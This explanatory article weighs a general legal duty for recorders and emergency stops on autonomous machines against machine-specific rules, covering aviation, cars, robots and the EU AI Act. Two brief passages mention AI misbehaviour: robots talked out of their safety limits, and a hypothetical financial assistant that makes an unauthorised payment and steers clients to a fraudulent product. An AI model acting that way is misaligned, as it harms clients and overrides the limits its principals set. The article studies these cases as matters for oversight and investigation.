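# Mandatory event recorders and emergency stops for autonomous machines

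## What event recorders and emergency stops are

An event recorder, popularly called a black box, is a protected device or software module that stores what a machine sensed, decided and did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. An emergency stop is a control that lets a person halt a machine with a single action, overriding its other functions. Governments began to require recorders on airliners in the 1960s, and by the 1870s inventors were patenting ways to stop a factory's engine from anywhere in the building. The present debate is about whether general rules should require both devices on all autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that choose and carry out actions over several steps without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, robots that plan their own routes through a warehouse, and software agents, which are AI models that can act through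 tools such as email or a payment account.

### Recorders in aircraft and cars

The flight recorder came out of a run of crashes that nobody could explain. Between 1952 and 1954 seven de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed and killed 110 people, and several of them broke up at high altitude with no survivors or witnesses. The National Museum of Australia's *Black box invented* tells how David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, sat through an inconclusive meeting of experts on the crashes and decided that they simply had too little data. He had recently seen a German dictaphone that recorded on steel wire. In 1954 he proposed putting such a device in the cockpit to record the crew's voices, together with flight data, in a crashproof container. (Investigators did eventually trace the Comet crashes to metal fatigue without any recorder, but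 only by way of the most comprehensive air crash investigation anyone had yet undertaken.)

Warren's prototype stored four hours of cockpit sound and took eight instrument readings four times a second. Australian officials showed little interest. British officials were more interested, although their aviation ministry at first asked only for instrument readings, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Black box flight recorder*. Australian officials became more interested after another unexplained accident in June 1960, when a Fokker F27 crashed while landing at Mackay, Queensland, killing 29 people. The board of inquiry could not determine the cause and recommended recorders for all airliners. The government made them compulsory the following year, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Black box flight recorders*.

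A large airliner now carries two recorders. The flight data recorder keeps the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020) gives the required minimum as 88 parameters, and an Airbus A380 records more than 2,800. The cockpit voice recorder keeps the crew's speech and radio traffic, plus a channel of cockpit noise, where an investigator may hear an alarm or the click of a switch. Both recorders continuously replace their oldest data with the newest. The memory has to survive an impact of 3,400 g, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C and 30 days under 20,000 feet of seawater, but some recorders are still destroyed.

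A car's event data recorder does much less. *Event Data Recorders* (2023), a regulation of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines it as a device or function that records how the vehicle was moving just before and during a crash, without sound or video. While the car drives, the recorder holds readings in a temporary memory that is constantly overwritten and goes blank if the power fails. It copies them into permanent memory when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or when an air bag or similar restraint fires. Under NHTSA's *Data capture*, the permanent memory must lock after a crash in which an air bag fires, so that nothing can overwrite it.

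The trigger threshold and the recording length determine what data an investigator will have. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by about 2.4 km/h, far below the threshold, so the regulation does not require the recorder to keep any data unless a restraint deploys. The 2006 rule required five seconds of speed, throttle and brake data at two readings a second, which at 100 km/h means one reading every 14 metres. NHTSA later judged five seconds often too short for crashes at intersections or where a car leaves the road. Its *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases in 20 seconds at ten readings a second from September 2028.

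### What separates a recorder from a log

A log is any automatic record of a system's operation, whether or not it is protected or intended for investigators. Almost every computer-controlled machine keeps one. Many airliners, for example, carry a quick access recorder, which takes the same data feed as the flight data recorder and can sample it faster. Airlines use it to monitor routine flying. It can hold more data than the flight data recorder, but it is not designed to survive a crash, so it may be less useful after a fire.

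Aircraft and car recorders differ most obviously in crash protection, but they also differ in timing. Aircraft recorders register each time the crew press the radio key, so that investigators can line up the flight data with the voice recording. If the clocks don't match, an effect can appear to come before its cause, even when both records are otherwise accurate. Car recorders are timed less precisely. NHTSA's tolerance allows a reading labelled one second before the crash to come from any point between 1.1 seconds before it and the crash itself, which is a wide margin for anyone trying to establish whether a driver braked in time.

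How long a recorder keeps its data matters as much as whether it survives a crash. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of its runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. The voice recorder was undamaged, but it ran on a two-hour loop and recorded over the approach before the airline's officials learned how serious the event had been. US accident investigators listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a recorder overwrote the evidence, and at least 14 more after that. The Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum to 25 hours for newly built aircraft and estimated the extra cost at no more than about $5,209 a unit.

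Investigators also need a way to read the recorded data. NHTSA requires car manufacturers to make retrieval tools or methods commercially available. Aircraft investigators depend on the recorder manufacturer's hardware and software. If the memory unit is badly damaged, they may have to read its chips one at a time and reassemble the data with the manufacturer's help.

### The emergency stop

An 1873 US patent, *Improvement in electrical stop-motions for machinery*, describes a battery with wires running to different parts of a mill, so that a change in the circuit at any point cuts off the steam. In the simplest version, the machinery runs while the circuit is complete and stops when it breaks, so a severed wire also stops the mill. An 1894 patent, *Stopping apparatus for engines*, describes a way to stop an engine from any of several stations in case of an accident to people or machinery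 in the works.

The modern requirements for emergency stops are in ISO 13850, from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. It must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The stop stays in effect until somebody deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The 2006 edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), specifies a red control on a yellow background where practicable. The control can be a button, rope, bar or foot pedal.

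ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, never as a replacement for them. It also exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk, so even the general standard for machinery does not call for a stop on every machine.

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 divides machine stops into three categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* explains how they differ in power, and wenglor's *Stop Category* covers which ones a designer may use when there is danger.

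| Category | How the machine comes to rest | Motor power afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the motion is no longer under control | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors stay powered and bring the machine to rest | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors stay powered and bring the machine to rest | On | No |

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a 50 kg casting at 2 metres per second when a worker hits the button. If a category 0 stop halts it in 0.2 seconds, the arm travels 20 centimetres, but the gripper must resist a sideways force of 500 newtons, roughly the casting's own weight. The arm may also swing off its path because each joint may brake as fast as it can, according to the *Glossaries* in one robot's manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to its path. The *Product manual* for the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, describes the motors slowing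 the arm and the power going off after about one second. If the arm takes that whole second to stop, the sideways force drops to 100 newtons, but the arm travels a metre. Category 0 would therefore be safer for a worker standing half a metre ahead of the arm, while category 1 would be safer for one standing where the casting might fly.

Neither category determines what happens to the gripper. If an electromagnet holds the 50 kg casting and the stop cuts its power too, the casting falls to the floor. For this reason, ISO notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may need to keep running. A system's safe state is the condition in which it poses the least danger once halted. For this arm, that means the motors are off, the brakes are engaged and the magnet stays on.

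ISO requires an emergency stop that a person can use without considering what will follow, because someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to think about deceleration. The designer therefore has to work out the effects of stopping beforehand.

### When the machine chooses and nobody stands beside it

An event recorder works without anyone's attention during an accident, and its data can help explain what happened and prevent later accidents. An emergency stop can interrupt an accident and protect the person in danger, but only if someone notices, reaches the control and acts in time. A stop that cuts all power can also erase readings still in temporary memory, which is why car makers who must store 20 seconds of data say they need larger reserves of backup power.

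Event recorders and emergency stops were both developed for machines with people in or near them. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case, because the hazard is obvious, pressing the button requires neither expertise nor permission, and stopping is generally safe. Each of these conditions can fail with an autonomous machine. A delivery robot on a pavement has no operator station where the button could be mounted. Its supervisor may be in another city, and a passer-by who sees it behaving oddly may not know whether it is malfunctioning or steering around something. Software agents are harder still to stop, because control is divided among several firms and, as Perez points out, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

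The safe state also depends on where the machine is. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor always stops in the same surroundings, so its designer can define the safe state once, but a driverless car might stop at the roadside or across a railway line. Engineers call a vehicle's safe state its minimal risk condition, for example standing at the roadside with the hazard lights on, and the car may have to keep driving for a while to reach it. The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to bring a high-risk AI system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

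Recorders have a similar problem, because much of what they store describes what a person did. NHTSA defines its brake reading by whether someone pressed the pedal and its throttle reading by how far the driver pushed the accelerator. ATSB values cockpit audio because around 80 per cent of aircraft accidents involve human factors. With no driver or crew, those channels are empty or misleading. The useful evidence is what the software detected, which options it evaluated and whether a person or the machine was in control, and a recorder can supply this only if it was built to store it.

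People who agree on these difficulties still disagree about the law. Some favour one rule for all autonomous machines, modelled on aviation. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) reports an equally broad proposal for recorders, though its proponents expected insurers, courts and customers to enforce it. Others want separate rules for each kind of machine, because cars, drones and factory presses fail and stop in different ways. Perez is among those who care less about the device than about who may stop a system, and on what evidence. Opponents of a mandate argue that the safety gains from compulsory devices would not justify the expense and loss of privacy.

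## The case for one rule covering all autonomous machines

Supporters of a single rule take their model from aviation, where airliners of every make carry recorders and an independent agency investigates crashes. The best-known version comes from Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, professor of human-centred computing at Oxford. Their 2017 paper, *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and the machine's internal status. According to the University of Oxford, they call the device "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

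### Why every robot should have a recorder

The argument starts from a forecast that robot accidents will become more common. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, point out that industrial robots work behind safety cages, in spaces laid out for them, with trained operators. Social robots, which in their definition include driverless cars, work among people without these protections. Their users may be children or frail people with no more preparation than a vacuum cleaner requires, and the homes and streets where they operate change constantly. Some of the possible harms are also new to accident investigators, such as a user coming to believe that a robot cares for her.

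This forecast relies more on reasoning than on data, because the data are poor. US occupational health researchers found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, but statistics on robots outside industry are even harder to find. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a national newspaper reported it.

After an accident, investigators want to know what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A robot's reason for acting may exist only as a temporary state of its software, which is lost unless something records it. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* repeats Winfield's argument that without an internal log, it will be "more or less impossible to tell what happened".

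Winfield and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman who lives with an assistive robot, slips off a chair in her kitchen. The robot is supposed to call for help if she falls, but it doesn't, and a neighbour finds her some time later. Rose remembers nothing after the fall. The neighbour did not notice the robot, and a paramedic saw it wandering about. The recorder adds details the witnesses can't provide. The robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub over the previous 24 hours, including when Rose fell, and its camera data contained errors. It had also asked aloud for help with the connection several times.

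The investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed to raise the alarm. They recommend a backup mobile connection and alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose. They also needed the cleaner's account that she wiped the robot with disinfectant every week, which had probably damaged its sensors. Both the accident and the recording were invented, so the case illustrates how an investigation might go but is no evidence that a real recorder would do as well. The research project also planned mock accidents with real robots and volunteer investigators to test the method.

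So far the argument would support a recorder in a care robot. To extend it to every robot, Winfield and his co-authors claim that all robots collect data from sensors, make decisions based on that data, and send commands to motors or other moving parts. A recorder that takes data from each of these three stages could therefore, in principle, go into any robot. The data should flow only from robot to recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot behaves.

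Jirotka, writing for bidt, the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, suggests that people trust flying despite its disasters partly because they can see an impartial investigation reconstruct what went wrong. She adds that the black box is a safety mechanism only as part of such an investigation. A law that required the device without appointing anyone to read it would therefore achieve little. Her version of the proposal covers "all robots (and some AIs)". Winfield's version, in Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2* (2021), covers robots and AIs without the qualifier "some".

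### What the draft standard records

Five years after the original proposal, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard, free for anyone to read and use, in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They expected it to help investigators and give designers data for finding faults, and they hoped it would let manufacturers share and sell general-purpose recorders. The draft applies only to social robots and specifies only the data and its format. It sets no hardware requirements, so it does not address whether the memory would survive a fire.

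The recorder keeps three types of record. Each record includes its length, the date and time it was written, and a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents, which will no longer match if the contents change.

| Record | Number kept | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; name and contact details of the person responsible; name and version of the recorder | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
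| Data data | One | Number of robot data records; date and time of the oldest and newest; where to write the next one | Fields defined by the manufacturer |
| Robot data | As many as fit, with the newest replacing the oldest | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor commands and actual positions; battery level; touch, infrared, motion and temperature readings; sound clips; camera images; commands and replies; decisions and reasons; Wi-Fi status |

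Two of the optional fields are especially useful for finding a cause. The first is a pair of entries that store the position the software commanded a motor to reach and the position it actually reached. If an arm strikes someone, the investigator would look at the motor or the joint if the two values differ, and at the software if they match. The second, the decision field, holds a four-digit code for the robot's next action, such as turning left or stopping, and a short text giving the reason. Manufacturers or operators choose their own codes, so the same number may mean different things on two robots.

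The draft suggests recording motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and spoken or typed commands as they occur. In one sample sequence, a user's order to halt appears at 27.1 seconds, between motor readings at 26 and 28 seconds. An investigator could tell from the readings that follow whether the robot obeyed.

A complete sample entry records the state of a simple wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors at 16:40:20 on 20 April 2022. The left wheel is at −175.54 and the right wheel at 102.09. Six sensors read 0.05, while sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15. The decision field gives code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected", and a comment explains that the robot is turning left to avoid something on its right. The stated reason fits the sensor readings. If all eight sensors had read 0.05, the investigator would want to know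 why the software reported an obstacle.

The draft standard may be too easy to comply with. Beyond the standard header and checksum, a robot data record has to contain only the time on the robot's clock, so a manufacturer could comply without storing any decisions. The sample entry omits even the clock time. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it will reveal accidental corruption but will not stop someone from altering a record and calculating a new checksum. Two of the draft's aims also conflict. Winfield and his co-authors want the recorder to help a robot answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that the robot would then have to read its own recorder, which breaks the rule that data flows only one way. Winfield called the draft incomplete and invited comments in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022).

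### The European Parliament's resolution

In May 2016, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee published its draft *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Under the draft's model licence, designers were to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" where these were consistent with reasonable design objectives. Neither the proposed resolution nor its annex mentioned a black box, but designers were to make a robot's decisions traceable and develop tracing tools. Winfield welcomed the tracing tools in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*.

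The black box appeared in the committee's final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, in January 2017. Parliament adopted the same wording on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The adopted text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), calls for advanced robots to carry a black box that records data on every transaction, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions". Unlike the 2016 draft, it also describes human control over intelligent machines "at all times" as essential. The kill switch stayed in the designers' licence, with the same qualification about reasonable design objectives.

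The resolution that supporters of a general rule sometimes cite as a precedent was not binding. It asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The black box appears in the main text under ethical principles, but not in the annex that sets out what the new law should contain. The annex includes the kill switch only as an item in a model licence within a proposed charter. The resolution's definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so its robot rules would not have covered programs that act only through software.

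Recording "the logic" of a decision is also harder than recording a motor's position. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) discusses a recorder that would store each internal state of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that an investigator could find out exactly why it chose wrongly. This is plausible for a robot that follows written rules. But the paper also warns that a complex learned system may weigh a million features at once, so any explanation simple enough for a person to follow will be partly inaccurate. If a law required the logic of every decision, investigators might therefore get only a simplified account of it.

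The Commission replied in May 2017 with a paper on its plans. According to the National Law Review, the plans covered product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

### Later proposals

Jacob Turner, a British barrister, made the case for a general stop in his book *Robot Rules* (2018). He discusses several laws for AI systems themselves, including one requiring a kill switch so that people can shut a system down. Such a rule is attractive to legislators who cannot predict how a new machine will fail, because a person can press the switch without knowing the cause.

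Gregory Falco, Ben Shneiderman and colleagues argued in *Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), the proposal that Stanford HAI reported, that broad ethical principles for AI were too costly and impractical to enforce. They proposed that independent auditors check highly automated systems instead. The auditors would look for an assessment of risks before use, an audit trail of the system's operation, and compliance with the law wherever the system runs. The audit trail, which serves as the black box, would cover systems as different as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis software, because auditors would check that an adequate trail exists, and what counts as adequate can vary between systems.

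The engineering body IEEE developed a similar idea in IEEE 7001, its 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which Winfield helped to write. The standard grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for several groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. A robot might score highly for users because it can explain itself in plain language, but poorly for investigators because it keeps no usable record. The standard is voluntary and applies to both physical robots and software. It gives designers and regulators a common scale without setting one score that every machine must reach.

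Robots that run on large AI models have revived the argument. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) conclude that current policies on industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not address all the concerns raised by embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. For example, researchers have shown that people can talk some of these robots out of their safety limits, as they can with a chatbot. Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification and for clearer rules on liability. Recorders would fit these proposals, because a court deciding who was at fault would need evidence of whether the robot misjudged a situation, broke down, or followed a malicious instruction. However, Perlo and colleagues also warn that the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation already overlap in confusing ways, and that new rules written without regard to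 existing ones could make robots less safe.

### The nearest thing to a general rule

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to putting the idea into law. Its requirements for logs and stops apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain products that EU law already requires an outside body to check. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which builds the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

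| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Creating logs | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life (Article 12) | No separate duty |
| Keeping logs | Keep logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months (Article 19) | Keep logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months (Article 26) |
| Stopping the system | Supply the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure (Article 14(4)(e)) | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; suspend use if the system may pose a serious risk (Article 26) |

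Other laws, especially those on personal data, may change the six-month minimum. Six months is about 4,380 hours, while an airliner's recorder keeps 25. But an airliner's recorder must store a long list of specified measurements, whereas Article 12 mostly describes what the logs are for. They must help identify dangerous situations, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

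The Act therefore requires a log but not an event recorder, since it does not call for a sampling rate, a common format or a memory that survives a crash. A provider must, however, hand over the logs under its control when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. The 2022 draft standard sets out a detailed format but gives no legal right of access.

The stop requirement is also flexible. Article 14 requires a stop button only "as appropriate and proportionate", and allows a "similar procedure" instead. A provider could reasonably argue that software for ranking job applicants needs only a way to suspend its use. For a machine that can hit someone, a much faster control would be appropriate, but the Act does not specify how fast.

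None of these duties applies yet. Under the original text, most would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from a year later. A 2026 amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

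The Act's coverage is also narrower than "all autonomous machines". Cars, aircraft, trains and ships remain under their own laws, and when the Commission adds rules on AI to those laws, it need only take the Act's requirements into account. Industrial machinery also has its own regulation. A driverless taxi is therefore largely outside Articles 12 and 14, though it is the kind of machine most people have in mind when they ask for a black box. A software agent that screens job applicants will normally have to keep logs, while one that books business travel will not. The EU sorts systems mainly by the harm they could do, and much less by whether they act autonomously.

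### Does a shared need justify one rule?

The case for a general duty to record is strongest for new kinds of machine. Under separate rules, a new kind of robot has no recorder until a regulator requires one, and regulators tend to do so after an accident that nobody can explain. Australia made recorders compulsory only after the Mackay crash. A general rule would put recorders in place before the first serious accident. It would also cover machines that fit no existing category, such as a robot that carries medicine, talks to patients and calls for help.

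A single rule is harder to justify for what the recorder should contain, because machines fail in different ways. The draft standard's two-second interval may be adequate for a care robot moving at 1 metre per second, which covers 2 metres between readings. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in that time and could brake and hit someone between readings. At the ten readings a second that NHTSA is phasing in, it covers 1.4 metres. The draft allows other intervals, but using the same one for both machines would either miss the car's crash or fill the care robot's memory for little purpose.

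For factory robots, a record of the machine's decisions may not be enough to explain an accident. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents involving robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running undisturbed, and many were associated with someone trying to fix a problem. Inadequate safeguarding was a significant cause. In most of these accidents the robot moved unexpectedly from the worker's point of view, although it may have been following its program. Even a perfect record might show only that, and investigators would still have to find out why a person was within the robot's reach.

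Supporters of a general rule largely accept that different machines need different recorders. Charisi and colleagues expected recorders and standards to vary by application, with a single mandatory standard for driverless cars. The 2020 paper likewise anticipated separate specifications for autonomous vehicles, healthcare robots and toys. "All robots should have one" therefore proposes a common duty with several technical specifications. Supporters of a general rule and supporters of separate rules then disagree mainly about whether a machine with no specification of its own must still keep a record.

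A better basis for a common rule may be access to the evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators should organise an inquiry into an AI system by what they can access, ahead of the type of system involved. Their example is an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and makes an unauthorised payment. The advisory firm that uses the assistant can read its prompts, logs and actions but cannot inspect the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. An outside regulator sees only the inputs and outputs and must request everything else. All three are investigating the same incident, but they can reach different conclusions with different degrees of confidence.

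Dehghantanha and Homayoun write about AI software and accept that different systems produce different kinds of evidence. But their point also applies to Rose's robot, since her family would have similarly depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. The same duty to preserve records and give them to an independent investigator could apply to a car, a care robot and a payment agent, even if their records had nothing in common. It would also address a weakness that a common data format would not, because a detailed recording is of little use to an investigator who cannot obtain it.

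Aviation is an awkward comparison here because air accident investigators collect evidence to prevent the next accident, and the rules restrict its use for punishment or legal claims. Winfield and colleagues describe this separation and say that investigation is about learning. But the 2017 proposal also presents the black box as essential to establishing accountability and responsibility, and Falco and colleagues' audits would check compliance with the law. A manufacturer that expects the recording to appear in court has a reason to record as little as the rule allows, and the draft standard would let it record very little. A general rule would need to settle who may use the data and for what purpose, apart from the objections to storing sound and pictures recorded in people's homes.

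The need to explain accidents does not justify requiring emergency stops, whose value depends on the machine. The general texts allow for this. The Parliament's kill switches had to fit "reasonable design objectives", the AI Act calls for a stop "as appropriate and proportionate", and ISO exempts machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk. Wrongly requiring a stop can also be more dangerous than wrongly requiring a recorder. A recorder that only receives data will cost money and may intrude on privacy, but it should not change how the machine moves. An unsuitable stop can cause an accident, for instance by cutting the motors of a drone above a crowd.

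## The case for separate rules for each kind of machine

Supporters of separate rules think a general duty to carry a recorder has much the same flaw as a general duty to fit a stop. A manufacturer learns very little from a recorder duty until somebody decides what the recorder measures, how often, for how long and what event starts it. The answers depend on how a particular machine moves and fails, so supporters want that machine's regulators to decide.

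In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, Peter Stone and colleagues concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ greatly from one field to another. They expected each industry to need its own rules as AI spread into it.

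Governments already regulate most machines by type. Vehicle rules for much of the world come from a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Even road vehicles were too broad a category for one recorder rule, so the forum's working group on recorders has produced separate regulations for cars (number 160), heavy vehicles (169) and cars that keep themselves in lane (157). GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists two more stages of work on crash recorders, due in March 2027 and November 2028.

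### What starts a car's recording

NHTSA wrote its recorder rule for crashes severe enough to fire an air bag. A speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds triggers the recorder, which is an average of 14.8 m/s². Tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 10 m/s² at best, so the recorder saves nothing when a driver brakes as hard as possible and stops just short of a child, unless a restraint also fires.

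That is a small loss when a person is driving. When software is driving, a near miss is worth recording, because every car of the same model may run the same software and make the same mistake. China's mandatory standard for automated driving recorders, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 44497-2024* (2024), has been in force since January 2026 and takes near misses into account. It describes two types of recorder. A Type I recorder stores data when particular events happen, including a collision or a request by the automated driving system to slow down at more than 5 m/s², whether or not the car hits anything. Braking at 5 m/s² stops a car travelling at 50 km/h in about 19 metres. To test the braking trigger, examiners have another vehicle cut into the test car's lane.

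A Type II recorder stores data for the whole time the automated system is active. Manufacturers of cars and light vans may choose either type, but buses and heavier lorries must have Type II. The difference matters when the software fails to detect something, such as a cyclist whom the car passes within a few centimetres. The software has not commanded hard braking and the car has hit nothing, so neither trigger operates, and only a Type II recorder would be sure to hold the data.

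The rules also differ on whether a car must have a recorder. The EU's General Safety Regulation (2019/2144) made one compulsory in new car models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. The US rule only specifies what a recorder must do if a manufacturer chooses to fit one. The practical difference looks small, since more than 99 per cent of US vehicles already have recorders, according to an estimate cited by the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. But because US recorders are optional, manufacturers had some leverage when NHTSA lengthened the required recording from 5 seconds to 20. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warned that the original deadline of September 2027 might force costly redesigns or even lead manufacturers to disable recorders.

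Suppliers told NHTSA that 15 extra seconds of recording could be expensive. Larger capacitors for backup power change the layout of the circuit board, its housing and the space it takes up in the car, and the manufacturer may then have to repeat its crash tests. The software must be finished 18 months before production. Advocates replied that the change needed little more than a software update and some extra memory, and an IEEE vehicle technology group agreed that the memory required was small.

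NHTSA kept the 20-second requirement but gave manufacturers more time. A quarter of each manufacturer's vehicles must comply from September 2028, rising by a quarter each year to all of them in September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. NHTSA estimates that the extra time will save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. Congress ordered the study that led to the change in December 2015, so even with its expert knowledge of the machine, NHTSA will have taken nearly 16 years to lengthen the recording by 15 seconds. Supporters of separate rules have to count this slow pace as a drawback of their approach.

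According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Regulation 160, which the EU uses for its car recorders, also requires a recorder to store the fact that a sensor had failed. An investigator can then tell whether the driver never braked or the brake sensor had failed.

### Who was driving?

A crash recorder shows how a car moved, but not necessarily whether a person or the software was in control. UNECE's Regulation 157 addresses this for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. Each car with such a system must carry a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. This recorder logs when someone turns the lane keeping system on or off and when that system signals the driver to take over. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, serious failures and the moment the crash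 recorder triggers.

An entry contains the type of event, the reason for it, the date, and the time to the nearest second, but not speed or steering angle. The manufacturer must also ensure that investigators can identify the software version installed at that moment, since an update may have changed the car's behaviour by the time they examine it.

Suppose a car reaches unexpected roadworks on a motorway. At 14:31:05 the system asks the driver to take over. At 14:31:09 the driver overrides it by steering, and at 14:31:10 the car hits a barrier. The entries show that the driver took over before the impact, after about four seconds' notice. Each time may be wrong by up to a second, so the notice could have been as short as two seconds or as long as six. The speed and braking data have to come from the crash recorder, so an investigator needs both devices. Regulation 157 connects them by requiring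 the lane keeping recorder to log when the crash recorder is triggered.

These entries take up very little memory. According to a note in the regulation, most national rules require room for 2,500 of them, which the note treats as six months of use. A recorder that stored ten decisions a second would fill that space in just over four minutes. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) estimates that such a detailed record, including the evidence behind each decision and the alternatives the robot rejected, would take up 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day for each robot. A fleet of 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months, the minimum retention period under the EU AI Act, although Temel projects that compression could cut this to 2 to 5 petabytes. A rule for one kind of machine can avoid most of this storage because its drafters know which events matter.

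Regulation 157 also prevents the driver from activating lane keeping unless the recorder is working. If the recorder fails on the road, the system must normally ask the driver to take over. A general rule requiring recorders would not achieve this unless it also specified what the machine should do when the recorder fails.

The best argument for separate rules is the difference in how machines must switch off. ISO's emergency stop has to work with a single action, at any time, and override every other function. Regulation 157 instead requires an off switch that is protected against accidental use, for example by a double press or a long hold, and the system must check that the driver is steering before it switches off. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the immediate danger of a collision has passed. It may also reduce or ignore the driver's steering or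 braking if it detects that this input is about to cause a crash.

Each approach suits its own machine. A press with its power off generally stays where it is, while a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second and still needs steering. A general law that copied the factory rule would therefore conflict with Regulation 157. To address the worry about a car that can overrule its driver, Regulation 157 also requires the recorder to make an entry each time the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

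### The 2026 rules for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum extended this approach to vehicles that need no driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets an international baseline, and each country decides how much of it to adopt.

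Vehicles must carry a data storage system whose safety data are available to the authorities, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The draft text, described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires protection against tampering, an electronic interface and standard formats. Manufacturers must also provide the information needed to interpret the data. The draft standard for social robots is weaker on this point because it lets manufacturers choose their own decision codes without publishing a key.

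TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that when a trigger occurs, the system starts a more detailed recording over time, so that regulators can compare what the vehicle did with what it should have done. A correction to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. Images may be the most useful evidence for a vehicle that navigates largely by camera, but the same requirement would make a care robot store pictures of somebody's bedroom.

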